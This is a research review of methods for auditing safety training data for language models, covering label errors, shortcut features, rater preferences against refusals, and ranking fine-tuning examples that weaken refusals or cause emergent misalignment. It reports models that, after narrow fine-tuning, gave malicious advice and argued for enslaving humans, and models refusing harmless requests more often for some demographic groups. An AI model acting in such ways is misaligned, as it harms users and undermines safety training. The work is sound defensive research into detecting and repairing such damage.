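A second check, on 200 random examples from each of three datasets, gave a much better result. Correction raised the share of right labels from about 91% to 95% for toxicity, from 89% to 96% for BeaverTails and from 92% to 97% for SafeRLHF. However, only about ten of the 200 toxicity comments would have had their labels changed, and the person who decided the true labels had first read ChatGPT's judgments and explanations. The earlier check covered a hundred times as many changed toxicity labels, so it is better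 evidence about them. That earlier check supports using the method to choose comments for people to review, since flagged labels were wrong about twice as often as unflagged ones.

The classifiers that detect harmful text gained about one percentage point or less in accuracy on three of the four conversation datasets. Zhu and colleagues didn't train a chat model on the corrected data, so the study doesn't show whether correcting labels makes a chat model safer.

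Zhu and colleagues also ran Docta on the Harmless data in its original form. They joined each pair of conversations into one long text, with a label for which was more harmful, and Docta flagged 5.4% of the pairs. Neighbours are a poor guide to whether these labels are correct, because swapping the two conversations reverses the correct label but hardly changes what the text is about. Two close neighbours can therefore have opposite labels that are both right. They add that ranking two harmful conversations, or two safe ones, can be subjective.

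### What is in the Helpful and Harmless dataset?

The Harmless data is part of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which developers have used to train more than 200 models. To build the Harmless data, Anthropic asked crowd workers to provoke a chatbot into giving harmful answers, then choose the more harmful of two responses. Anthropic did not give the workers a definition of harm.

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, used k-means to sort the workers' prompts into ten clusters. Nine covered kinds of harm, such as theft, drugs, violence and invasions of privacy. The researchers named the tenth "irrelevant" because its prompts, such as "does time flow forward only, or does it move differently also?", would not lead a model to produce anything harmful. These prompts were similar enough to form a cluster, so a search for isolated examples might have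 missed them.

The researchers then read 4,200 (10%) of the responses that workers had preferred as less harmful. Only 11.8% were what the researchers would expect from a safe assistant, such as a refusal or an explanation of why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by repeating the question or producing a string of symbols. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and the workers had preferred them only because the alternative was worse.

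Few of these would count as label errors, because the workers had followed their instructions and the problem was in the responses they had to choose from. A model trained on this data could learn that a nonsensical answer is better than a harmful one, but it would see few examples of a good refusal. The audit also helps explain the high error rate that Zhu and colleagues found. If 43.7% of the preferred conversations are harmful, splitting the pairs into single conversations mislabels at least 22% of them, more than the 15.1% of labels that Docta changed.

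Chehbouni and colleagues found a possible shortcut feature by counting words. "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmless part of the dataset, while "old", "young" and "American" appeared more often in the helpful part. A model could learn to treat the mention of a religion as a sign of danger. The researchers trained three small language models on versions of the data and concluded that the dataset can make models refuse harmless requests more often for some demographic groups than for others.

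### Giving each number in the vector a meaning

Chehbouni and colleagues had a list of 50 identity terms to count, but an auditor looking for a cue that nobody has thought of needs to check thousands of possible features at once. An ordinary text vector doesn't help much, because its individual numbers have no clear meaning. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a vector in which most of the numbers correspond to named features.

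A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a language model's activations as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero. For an activation vector x, it computes

a = σ(Wx + b)

where W and b are learned numbers and σ is a simple function that helps keep most features at zero. Training pushes the autoencoder to keep few features active while still allowing a second layer to rebuild x from a. The features that result often match ideas a person can recognise, such as mentions of dogs.

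Jiang and colleagues build the vector for a text in four steps.

1. A "reader" model processes the text. They used Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, whoever or whatever had written the text.
2. For each token, the autoencoder turns the activations at the model's 50th layer into 65,536 features.
3. For each feature, the method keeps the highest activation on any token. If the dog feature has values of 0, 0.2 and 3.1 on three tokens, the text gets 3.1.
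4. A language model names each feature by comparing ten passages that activate it with ten that don't. This needs doing only once.

These vectors capture how a text behaves as well as its topic. When the researchers searched for "model stuck in repetitive loop", an ordinary encoder returned a text about loops, while the named features returned a text that kept repeating the same French phrase. The researchers also grouped 1,000 solutions to maths word problems. Ordinary vectors grouped them by subject, such as money or time, while vectors limited to features related to step-by-step reasoning grouped them by how they explained the answer.

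To compare two datasets, the method counts how many texts in each contain each feature and lists the largest differences. This cost between an eighth and a half as much as having a language model read and compare the texts, partly because the vectors can be reused in later comparisons. The vectors do take more computation than ordinary text vectors.

### Features that occur together too often

Shortcuts involve two things that occur together, so Jiang and colleagues also score pairs of features. If pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of texts with each feature and pᵢⱼ is the share with both, the score is

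ln(pᵢⱼ / (pᵢ pⱼ)) / (−ln pᵢⱼ)

Suppose two features each occur in 1% of texts and occur together in 0.8%. If they were unrelated, they would occur together in 0.01%, so the overlap is 80 times the rate expected by chance. The score is ln 80 / −ln 0.008 = 4.38 / 4.83, or about 0.91. A score of 1 means the features always appear together, and 0 means they are unrelated.

Many high-scoring pairs are obvious, such as "dog" and "pet". The method therefore keeps only pairs whose names have dissimilar text vectors.

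To test it, the researchers planted ten texts among 990 ordinary ones. The planted texts combined Croatian with many emojis, baseball rules with slang, and conservative economic opinions with an academic tone. The method recovered these combinations. A language model that read the same texts did not find the combinations reliably, and shuffling the texts could change its answer. The combinations are unusually obvious, so the test shows that the method can find rare patterns but not how well it finds subtle ones.

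In 5,000 real comments from Civil Comments, features for offensive language occurred together with features for race, gender and religion. This pattern resembles the link between identity terms and harmful prompts in the Helpful and Harmless dataset, but the method found it without a list of terms.

An auditor looking for unsafe examples should be careful with this autoencoder, because only 61,521 of its 65,536 features have names. Jiang and colleagues think Goodfire, the company that released it, may have removed many of the harmful ones. Those may be the features a safety audit most needs.

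### "I hope it is correct"

Jiang and colleagues then searched for shortcuts in data that the Allen Institute for AI used to fine-tune Tulu-3, an open chat model. This data consists of requests paired with answers for the model to imitate, so there are no labels to check. They took 10,000 examples and looked for features of the requests that correlated with features of the answers.

Features for maths, lists and LaTeX (a format for writing equations) in the requests were correlated with a feature for hope in the answers. This made little sense until the researchers read the examples and found that many answers to maths problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The model that generated the data had received a formatting instruction to include this phrase. A language model searching the same data had not found the pattern.

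To check whether Tulu-3 had learned to use the phrase, they wrote new requests that varied five features, including whether the problem had several parts and whether it involved a character. Tulu-3 used the phrase when answering maths problems with both of these features. It also used the phrase for some programming problems, so the habit had spread beyond maths. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model built from the same base model, never used the phrase.

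The phrase is harmless, but the experiment links a pattern in the data to a habit in the trained model. It also took a lot of human judgment, because 61,521 named features make about 1.9 billion possible pairs, and a person has to decide which of the top-scoring ones matter. Short excerpts may not be enough for this. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, had five PhD students use a similar tool to study a classifier's errors. Some of the students couldn't tell from the excerpts whether the classifier or the label was wrong.

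### What do raters reward?

Movva and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder to explain preference data. They compute a vector for each answer in a pair, subtract one from the other and train the autoencoder on the differences. Swapping the answers reverses the sign of the difference, which avoids the problem with joining the answers into one text. Each dataset gets its own autoencoder with only 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair. A language model names the features, and the researchers discard any name that doesn't predict where the feature is active.

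They then estimate how each feature z affects the chance that a rater chooses the first answer:

P(first answer chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here σ turns the sum into a probability and ℓ is the difference in length. Including length matters because many raters prefer longer answers, and a feature that merely correlates with length would otherwise look important.

The features predicted choices with an average AUROC of 67% across seven datasets, compared with 77% for a reward model. In one dataset, raters had explained some of their choices in writing. At least one active feature matched the explanation in 60% of these cases, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. The table lists some of the features and the change in an answer's chance of being chosen associated with each.

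| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 points |
| Helpful and Harmless | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 points |

The result for sustainability looks like a shortcut. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because three quarters of the raters in Community Alignment described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these choices could still learn to give lower scores to any answer that mentions sustainability, even when it is relevant.

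The result for refusals is more worrying in data from LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots and vote for one. The refusal feature was strongest in pairs where one chatbot had correctly refused a harmful request and the other had often complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer. Neighbour scores would probably miss these examples, because voters mostly made the same unsafe choice in similar pairs. The Helpful and Harmless raters had the opposite preference, so a developer who mixes the two datasets trains on conflicting signals.

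Movva and colleagues reversed the choice in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where random guessing would score 25%. Its scores for other abilities, such as maths and following instructions, did not change significantly. They didn't use the reward model to train a chat model.

The voters may well have preferred the answers they chose, so the reversed votes were not errors in the usual sense. Reversing them replaces the voters' preference with a developer's safety policy. LMArena also ranks chatbots by these votes, so reversing them changes the ranking. When the researchers recalculated it with the reversed votes, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points on LMArena's rating scale, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

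## Can activations pick out harmless-looking examples that weaken refusals?

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when every request and answer looks harmless, unlike the unsafe votes in the LMArena data, which any reader could spot. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the chat model Llama 3.1 on 100 random examples from Alpaca, a widely used set of everyday requests and answers. The model's attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests it complied with, rose from 6% to 75%. In emergent misalignment, by contrast, the fine-tuning examples are bad in some narrow way.

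If some harmless-looking examples weaken refusals more than others, an auditor might be able to identify them from the model's activations or gradients, though not by searching the data for harmful content.

### Comparing ordinary examples with harmful ones

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, tested two ways to rank harmless-looking examples that might weaken refusals. Both start from ten harmful requests with harmful answers. The first takes the last layer's vector for the final token of each answer and finds the ordinary examples with the most similar vectors.

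The second method multiplies gradients, as TracIn does, to estimate how training on an ordinary example would affect the loss on harmful answers. The score for an example z is

g(z) · g_harm − g(z) · g_safe

where g_harm is the average gradient of the harmful answers and g_safe is the average for the same requests with safe answers. The method uses only the first ten tokens of each answer, which usually show whether the model is refusing.

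Subtracting the second term was essential. Without it, the 100 lowest-ranked Alpaca examples weakened refusals more than the 100 highest-ranked, with attack success rates of 53% and 47%. With the subtraction, the rates were 4% for the lowest-ranked and 67% for the highest-ranked.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on 100 examples from Alpaca or from Dolly, a similar dataset. Before fine-tuning, the model had complied with none of the harmful requests.

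| How they chose the 100 examples | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| By representation | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| By gradient | 66.5% | 53.3% |

For comparison, 100 openly harmful examples gave a rate of 65.8%. But ranking by representation failed on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where the highest-ranked examples gave a rate of 18% and the lowest-ranked gave 47%.

### How LARF scores an example

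In *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) suspected that some layers matter more for refusals than others. Their method, LARF, finds the layer that matters most for them and uses its activations.

1. It starts with 110 harmless requests that use dangerous-sounding words, such as "kill time". Models sometimes refuse these by mistake, so a small change to the model can change the number of refusals.
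2. It strengthens and weakens one layer at a time, multiplying the layer's weights by 1.1 and 0.9, then by 1.2 and 0.8. It picks the layer where this changes the number of refusals most for the size of the adjustment. In Llama 3.1, this was the 13th layer.
3. It takes 100 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and with a harmful answer. It records the chosen layer's activations at the final token and averages them separately for the refusals (r_safe) and the harmful answers (r_unsafe).
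4. It scores each fine-tuning example, with activations r, by

score = sim(r, r_unsafe) − sim(r, r_safe)

An example with a similarity of 0.60 to the harmful answers and 0.52 to the refusals scores 0.08. If all the vectors are scaled to length 1, the score equals r · (r_unsafe − r_safe). LARF therefore ranks examples by how far they lie along the direction from refusals to harmful answers.

To check the ranking, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on different sets of 1,000 Alpaca examples and tested it on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. The attack success rate was 3.5% before fine-tuning, 18.5% after training on random examples, 39% after training on the highest-scoring examples and 0% after training on the lowest-scoring ones.

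In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated this test while developing a rival method. They got 14% with random examples, 30% with LARF's highest-scoring examples and 0% with its lowest-scoring ones. Their starting rate was 9.5% for Llama 3.1 and 3.5% for the older Llama 3. Li and colleagues report these two figures in reverse, so one of the papers may have swapped the models.

### LARF and its rivals

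Li and colleagues compared LARF with three other methods. Bi-Anchoring is another name for He and colleagues' gradient method. GradSafe, originally a detector of unsafe requests, replaces each dataset answer with "Sure" and compares the resulting gradient with those of unsafe requests. SEAL trains a separate ranker to favour examples that help a model do well on a large, trusted dataset.

The table gives HarmBench results for Llama 3.1 after training on the 1,000 Alpaca examples that each method ranked highest or lowest. A good method should have a high rate in the first column and a low rate in the second.

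| Method | Highest-ranked examples | Lowest-ranked examples | Processor hours to rank Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| LARF | 39.0% | 0.0% | 0.5 |
| Bi-Anchoring | 12.5% | 3.0% | 12 |
| GradSafe | 5.0% | 33.5% | 5.3 |
| SEAL | 13.0% | 13.0% | 48 |

LARF's highest-scoring examples did the most damage in 15 of 18 combinations of model, dataset and safety test, and tied for the most in one. GradSafe's did more damage in the other two. The SEAL results look unreliable because the paper reports identical rates for SEAL's highest-ranked and lowest-ranked examples in all 18 combinations. Most of the SEAL figures in Zhang and colleagues' version of this test match those in the paper, so they aren't an independent check.

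Zhang and colleagues also tried Llama Guard, an ordinary classifier of unsafe text. With Llama 3, the 1,000 Dolly examples it rated most unsafe raised the HarmBench rate to 84.5%, almost as high as LARF's 86%. So some Dolly examples aren't so harmless, such as a high-risk one shown in the paper that explains how to fake a fever to skip school. But Llama Guard was much worse than LARF at finding safe examples. The 1,000 it rated safest gave a rate of 54.5%, compared with 3.5% for LARF's lowest-scoring examples. On Alpaca, the examples Llama Guard rated most unsafe also weakened refusals less than LARF's highest-scoring ones.

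### What happens when an auditor removes the examples?

An auditor would normally remove a small part of a dataset and train on the rest. This is a harder test for a ranking, because the remaining data still includes many examples with middling scores.

Li and colleagues took 10,000 examples from each of three datasets, covering programming, medical questions and maths. They removed the 2,000 highest-scoring examples and compared the result with removing 2,000 at random. For Llama 3, the attack success rate on DirectHarm4, another set of harmful requests, fell from 28% to 22% with the programming data but only from 29.25% to 28.75% with the medical data. Across three models and three datasets, the improvement ranged from nothing to 6 points, and in five of the nine cases it was less than one point. Scores on the tasks themselves hardly changed.

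Filtering helped much more when Zhang and colleagues removed 2,000 of 10,000 examples from Alpaca or Dolly. These are HarmBench results.

| Model and dataset | Before fine-tuning | Trained on all examples | Filtered with LARF | Filtered with DataShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 3.5% | 21.5% | 7.5% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1, Alpaca | 9.5% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 6.5% | 51.5% | 18.5% | 12.5% |
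| Llama 3.1, Dolly | 9.5% | 80.0% | 52.0% | 37.5% |

The paper also covers Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 trained on Dolly, but some rows for these two models have identical figures, probably because of a copying error.

DataShield also computes a direction from refusals to harmful answers. It averages the activations over the whole answer instead of using only the last token, then subtracts the activations at the end of the request. The difference is meant to measure how much more likely the model would be to comply after learning that answer. DataShield took three times as long as LARF to rank 10,000 examples, but still only half an hour on one processor.

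Several differences could explain why the gains were larger here. Li and colleagues' filtering test adjusted only two weight matrices in each layer, while Zhang and colleagues adjusted seven, so there may have been more damage to prevent. Alpaca and Dolly also contain a wider mix of requests. And Zhang and colleagues compared filtering with training on the full dataset, not with removing the same number of examples at random. Even after filtering, every model in the table complied with more harmful requests than it had before fine-tuning.

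### Does the damage fall steadily with the score?

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, also tested examples from the middle of the ranking. They ranked each dataset with LARF, took five groups of 1,000 examples spaced from top to bottom, and fine-tuned a separate model on each group. The table gives attack success rates on a third set of harmful requests.

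| Model and dataset | Highest scores | Second group | Third group | Fourth group | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, Dolly | 84% | 71% | 13% | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen3, Alpaca | 14% | 22% | 4% | 1% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1, Dolly | 61% | 69% | 33% | 44% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1, Alpaca | 65% | 35% | 44% | 13% | 5% |
| Llama 2, Dolly | 1% | 3% | 16% | 7% | 2% |
| Llama 2, Alpaca | 1% | 2% | 2% | 7% | 2% |

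LARF separated the most and least damaging examples well for Llama 3.1, and for Qwen3 with Dolly. It failed on Llama 2, where the highest-scoring examples were among the least damaging. The rate never fell steadily from one group to the next, so removing only the highest-scoring examples can leave many damaging ones behind. Some of the reversals may be due to chance, since the standard deviation was as high as 17 points when He and colleagues repeated the same fine-tuning with different random seeds.

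Wang and colleagues' own method, SQSD, did better on this test, with a steady fall in 10 of 12 cases. It trains one copy of the model to be safer and another to give harmful answers. It then measures whether a training step on each example would move the model more towards the harmful copy or the safe one.

### Is the score just measuring length and lists?

LARF's highest-scoring examples differ from the rest of the data in format and length. Among the 1,000 highest-scoring Alpaca examples for Llama 3.1, 872 had answers written point by point, compared with an average of about 276 per 1,000. Answers in the top 1,000 averaged 349 tokens, compared with 138 for the whole dataset and 48 for the lowest-scoring 1,000. DataShield's high-risk examples from Dolly were also longer, and more of them were brainstorming or open-ended questions.

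How LARF builds its direction could produce this pattern. Refusals tend to be short and harmful answers long and detailed, so the direction between their averages may partly track length. The selection test also doesn't separate length from other causes of damage, because training on the highest-scoring examples used about two and a half times as much answer text as training on random ones.

Format alone can weaken refusals, though. He and colleagues took 100 random Alpaca examples and rewrote the answers as lists, for instance by putting "1." at the start. After fine-tuning on the rewritten examples, attacks on Llama 2 succeeded 55.5% of the time, compared with 13% after fine-tuning on the originals. This may be because the model learns to begin with "1." rather than "I'm sorry", and the first few words largely determine whether it refuses.

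A score that tracks lists may still be useful, because lists can weaken refusals, but an auditor may not need a model's activations to find them. Choosing 100 list examples at random gave a rate of 39.4%, compared with 13% for random examples and 71% for the examples He and colleagues chose by representation. The examples chosen by representation were also all lists, so the representations had captured something more than the format. Neither Li and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues compared their method with removing the longest answers, which would show how much the activations add.

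Gradient methods can have the opposite bias, toward short answers. When Wang and colleagues didn't scale each example's gradient to a standard size, short answers got higher scores, and the gap between SQSD's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring groups shrank from 69 points to 13.

A much larger experiment suggests that damaging examples aren't always long. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) scored all 939,343 examples in the Tulu 3 fine-tuning dataset by how closely their gradients matched those of known unsafe answers. To reduce computation, they used a very small model and computed gradients for only its last four blocks of layers, which took about an hour on eight processors. They then removed the highest-scoring 20% and fine-tuned other models on the rest.

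The test attack added an optimised string of text to each harmful request. The attack success rate for a small Qwen 3 model was 37% after filtering, compared with 48% for the full dataset, 52% after random removal and 46% after filtering with He and colleagues' method. The rate was 47% when a language model judged the examples and removed the least safe 20%. The other three models also improved, by 5 to 8 points compared with the full dataset.

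In six of the dataset's 11 main parts, the removed examples were at least 20% shorter than those kept, and they were more than 5% longer in only one. If these examples weaken refusals, length alone can't explain which data is damaging. In one set of maths problems, the removed examples were also more likely to include failed attempts to run code. Reddy and colleagues describe such patterns as suggestive because they didn't test whether any of these patterns caused the damage.

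The filter also removed 39% of WildJailbreak, a part of Tulu 3 that includes refusals of harmful requests. Some of those refusals were probably useful, which may help explain why removing more data gave worse results. For a small Llama model, the attack success rate was 38% with no filtering, 30% with 20% of the data removed, and 39% with 40% removed.

### The damage that filtering leaves

Guo and colleagues tested whether choosing the safest-looking examples would be enough. They ranked the examples in Alpaca by comparing each one's gradient with that of harmful data, as He and colleagues had suggested, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on the 100 lowest-ranked examples. The attack success rate was 53%, compared with 76% for 100 random examples. A second gradient ranking gave 67%.

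Li and colleagues found that LARF's lowest-scoring examples barely weakened refusals, but they used LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added numbers. Guo and colleagues changed every number in the model. When they used LoRA instead, 100 random examples did not weaken Llama 3.1's refusals, although 5,000 raised its attack success rate to 45%. So the training method can matter as much as the choice of examples.

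Repairing the model afterwards may also be easier than finding every damaging example. After Guo and colleagues fine-tuned models on 100 ordinary examples, training on ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0%. After fine-tuning on 5,000 ordinary examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Forcing answers to begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" also helped, without further training. This suggests that the models could still recognise harmful requests but had become more likely to answer them. Zhang and colleagues reached the same conclusion from activations.

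*A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) counts more than thirty methods for preventing or repairing this kind of damage, including changes to the training process and to the finished model. Li and colleagues themselves say that filtering alone can't fully prevent the loss of safety, and recommend combining it with safer fine-tuning methods.

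## Which training examples cause broad misalignment, and what finds them?

Fine-tuning a model on examples that are bad in one narrow way can make it behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 by training models to write insecure code. The models then gave malicious advice and argued for enslaving humans, although all the training data was about programming. Reddy and colleagues recount that secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did insecure code written for a stated educational purpose. Other researchers have since produced the same effect with bad medical, legal and career advice.

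Researchers measure broad misalignment by asking the fine-tuned model questions such as "If you were ruler of the world, what would you do?" and having another language model judge the answers.

Nearly all of these experiments used training text written by a language model. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also tested human answers to chemistry questions from Stack Overflow. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but both caused some. How bad an example looks may therefore be a poor predictor of how much misalignment it causes.

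### From a test answer to a trait

Influence functions are usually used to explain the loss on one test answer, but a single answer contains more than the trait an auditor cares about. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) describe a misaligned answer about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and free speech laws. Influence functions traced it mainly to training examples about subjects such as legal terms and tax relief, which don't explain the malice.

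Their method, also called Concept Influence, traces a trait instead. It starts from a concept direction v, which is a direction in one layer's activations that tracks a trait such as malice. The direction can come from a simple classifier trained on the activations or from a sparse autoencoder. If a(x) stands for the layer's activations on a text x, then

f(x) = v · a(x)

measures how strongly the trait is present. Concept Influence puts f in place of the test loss in the influence formula:

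I(z) = −∇f(x_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A positive score means that giving training example z more weight would strengthen the trait in the test text. The paper omits the minus sign. The test texts are the fine-tuned model's worst answers.

This takes as long to compute as an ordinary influence function. Kowal and colleagues reach two much cheaper scores through a series of simplifications.

1. They ignore the Hessian, as TracIn does. The score becomes −∇f(x_test) · ∇L(z).
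2. They split both gradients at the chosen layer. Let J_test and J_z be tables showing how the activations for the test text and the training example change with each parameter, and let g be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. The score is then −vᵀ (J_test J_zᵀ) g.
3. They replace the product in brackets with the identity matrix, which leaves −v · g. The test text has now dropped out of the formula.
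4. The direction −g is the way the activations would have to move to make the training answer more likely. They approximate it by subtracting the activations for the model's own answer y′ from those for the dataset's answer y. This gives the **projection difference**, v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)].
5. They drop the model's own answer, which leaves the **vector filter**, v · a(x, y).

The third step makes the strongest assumption, which is that training on any example moves the activations for a test text in exactly the direction that would reduce the example's own loss. This isn't guaranteed, so the evidence for the low-compute scores has to come from retraining.

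The steps connect influence functions to representation maps. The activations a(x, y) are a representation of the training example, and the vector filter measures how far along the direction v that representation lies. Projection difference measures how far apart the representations of the dataset's answer and the model's own answer are along v. LARF's score is essentially a vector filter whose direction runs from refusals to harmful answers.

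The two low-compute scores, the vector filter and projection difference, can disagree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dataset's accurate answer to a history question about a massacre is at position 6 along the malice direction, and the model's own answer would be at 5.5. The dataset's answer to a question about savings recommends a scam and is at 4, while the model's own answer would be at 1. The vector filter ranks the history answer as more dangerous, 6 against 4. Projection difference ranks the scam answer far higher, 3 against 0.5, because the model already writes about massacres in much the same way and has little to learn from that example.

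### How well do the cheap scores work?

Kowal and colleagues timed the methods on 1,000 training examples.

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Influence functions | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |

The times for Concept Influence and influence functions exclude the time spent approximating the inverse Hessian, so the real gap is larger. Projection difference takes longer than the vector filter because the model has to generate its own answer to every request in the dataset.

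The researchers tested the rankings by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 on four datasets, covering biased political opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice and wrong answers to school maths problems. Half the examples in each dataset were sound. They removed the highest- or lowest-scoring examples, retrained the model, and had a language model rate its answers for malice from 0 to 100.

For malice in Qwen2.5, Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. Projection difference and the vector filter, which need little compute, both beat ordinary influence functions on the opinions and the medical advice. On the maths problems, projection difference was less reliable than influence functions, and the vector filter sometimes failed entirely to identify the bad examples. One answer in that dataset wrongly gives 144 as the total for someone who sold 48 hair clips in April and half as many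 in May. The error isn't malicious, so the answer probably doesn't lie far along a malice direction, even if training on many like it does some harm.

Concept Influence wasn't always the best method. For sycophancy in Qwen2.5, projection difference did better on the opinions and medical advice datasets. The researchers suggest this is because Qwen2.5 was already somewhat sycophantic, so comparing each dataset answer with the model's own showed which examples would make it more sycophantic.

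Training on a small part of a dataset can also cause more misalignment than training on all of it. Training on the full insecure code dataset gave a malice score of about 1, while training only on the examples that the influence methods ranked highest gave a score about ten times as high.

The researchers then tried the methods on real data, the English part of OpenAssistant Conversations (OASST1). Volunteers wrote the collection, and about 2% to 3% of its messages are toxic. The researchers trained a base model, which had not yet learned to act as an assistant.

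| Training data | Harm score | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 38 |
| All of OASST1 | 2.3 | 67 |
| The 5% that the vector filter rated safest | 0.8 | 67 |

The method that used the least compute worked best here, perhaps because openly toxic messages are easy to find along a malice direction. Some of the improvement may come from using less data, since the harm score rose with the amount of training data. The harm scores are also very low on a scale of 0 to 100, so this test covers a much milder problem than the one produced by datasets built to cause misalignment.

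### Is all bad advice equally damaging?

A method that separates good examples from bad ones can't narrow down a dataset in which every example is bad. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied whether some bad examples still matter more than others. They fine-tuned OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, then asked it 44 questions ten times each. A judge model classified 45% of the answers as misaligned, compared with less than 5% before fine-tuning.

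To compute influence, they needed a measure of misalignment that ignored what the answers had in common, such as being in English or giving advice. They weighted each of ten answers per question by its alignment score minus the average for that question, so answers more aligned than average got positive weights and less aligned ones got negative weights. They used EK-FAC to approximate the Hessian.

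They then removed 20% of the examples and retrained the model, repeating each test with 12 combinations of starting parameters and data order. For comparison, they ranked the same examples with WildGuard, a classifier of harmful text. WildGuard labeled all of the examples unsafe, but with different probabilities, which they could still use to rank them.

| Examples removed | Ranked by influence | Ranked by WildGuard |
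|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring 20% | 40% misaligned | No significant change from 45% |
| Lowest-scoring 20% | Almost 55% misaligned | About 47% misaligned |

Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed the rate. Removing the least influential examples made the model worse, even though those examples were also bad advice. They seem to dilute the more damaging ones.

The differences were larger when the researchers trained only on selected examples. They sorted the data by influence and trained a separate model on each tenth. The model trained on the most influential tenth had a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher than one trained on a random tenth, and the model trained on the least influential tenth had a rate about 20 points lower. The rate mostly fell from each tenth to the next, so the scores were informative in the middle of the ranking too. In another test,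 they trained a model on only the top 1% of examples, about 59 pieces of advice, repeating them until it had trained for as long as it would on the full dataset. This produced most of the misalignment, while doing the same with the bottom 1% produced hardly any.

The most influential examples tend to be confident and absurd. One tells a mobile developer who wants to move into research to wait for NASA to offer a job as lead scientist. The least influential are closer to mediocre advice, such as recommending a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. But a language model's ratings of the examples for qualities such as wrongness, confidence and potential harm correlated only moderately with influence, and filtering by those ratings changed the misalignment rate less than filtering by influence did. Length and training loss predicted almost nothing.

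Influence may partly reflect how well an example teaches the narrow task. A model trained on the least influential 20% of examples gave bad career advice slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for a model trained on all of them. Across several models and datasets, Zhang and colleagues found that broad misalignment usually increased as training loss fell. They varied the learning rate schedule to look for a model that learned the narrow task equally well with less broad misalignment, but found no clear case. An auditor who removes the most influential examples may therefore be slowing the learning of bad advice in general, rather than removing a special group that turns the model malicious.

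### Bad examples and consequential ones

Paulo and colleagues also mixed the bad career advice with an equal amount of good advice. WildGuard now separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.98%, compared with 91.7% for influence scores. Yet removing the 20% of examples with the highest influence left the model slightly less misaligned than removing the 20% that WildGuard rated most harmful, even though WildGuard's 20% included more of the bad advice.

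This result depends on how much data the auditor can remove. Half of the mixture was bad advice, so even after a perfect classifier removed 20% of the data, three of every eight remaining examples would be bad. That is why it matters which bad examples are removed first. An auditor who could remove half of the data would probably do better with WildGuard, which would remove nearly all of the bad advice, than with influence scores, which would leave some of it in and remove good advice instead. When the researchers trained only on the safest 20% by either method, the model didn't become misaligned.

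A harm classifier also ranks examples the same way for every model, whereas influence depends on the model. Repeating the influence calculation for the same model with different random seeds gave rankings with a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad advice about cars and sometimes negative for career and education advice. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores still worked, but usually less well than using OLMo's own. Models from the same family weren't clearly better substitutes, and a ranking could transfer well from one model to another but poorly in the opposite direction.

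A bigger practical problem is that the influence scores came from a model that was already misaligned. Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients could be used to detect the risk before a model became misaligned. They scored 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code by how similar each example's gradient was to the gradients of harmful answers on other subjects. The table shows how well the score separated insecure from secure code.

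| Model | AUROC before training on insecure code | AUROC afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 43.1% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 55.2% | 60.4% |

The gradients were almost useless before fine-tuning, so this method can help explain emergent misalignment but can't yet prevent it. Using another model's harmful answers was also risky. Mistral's score still worked with Qwen's answers, at 83.2%, but Qwen's score fell to 24.7% with Mistral's answers, meaning it usually ranked secure code as more dangerous than insecure code.

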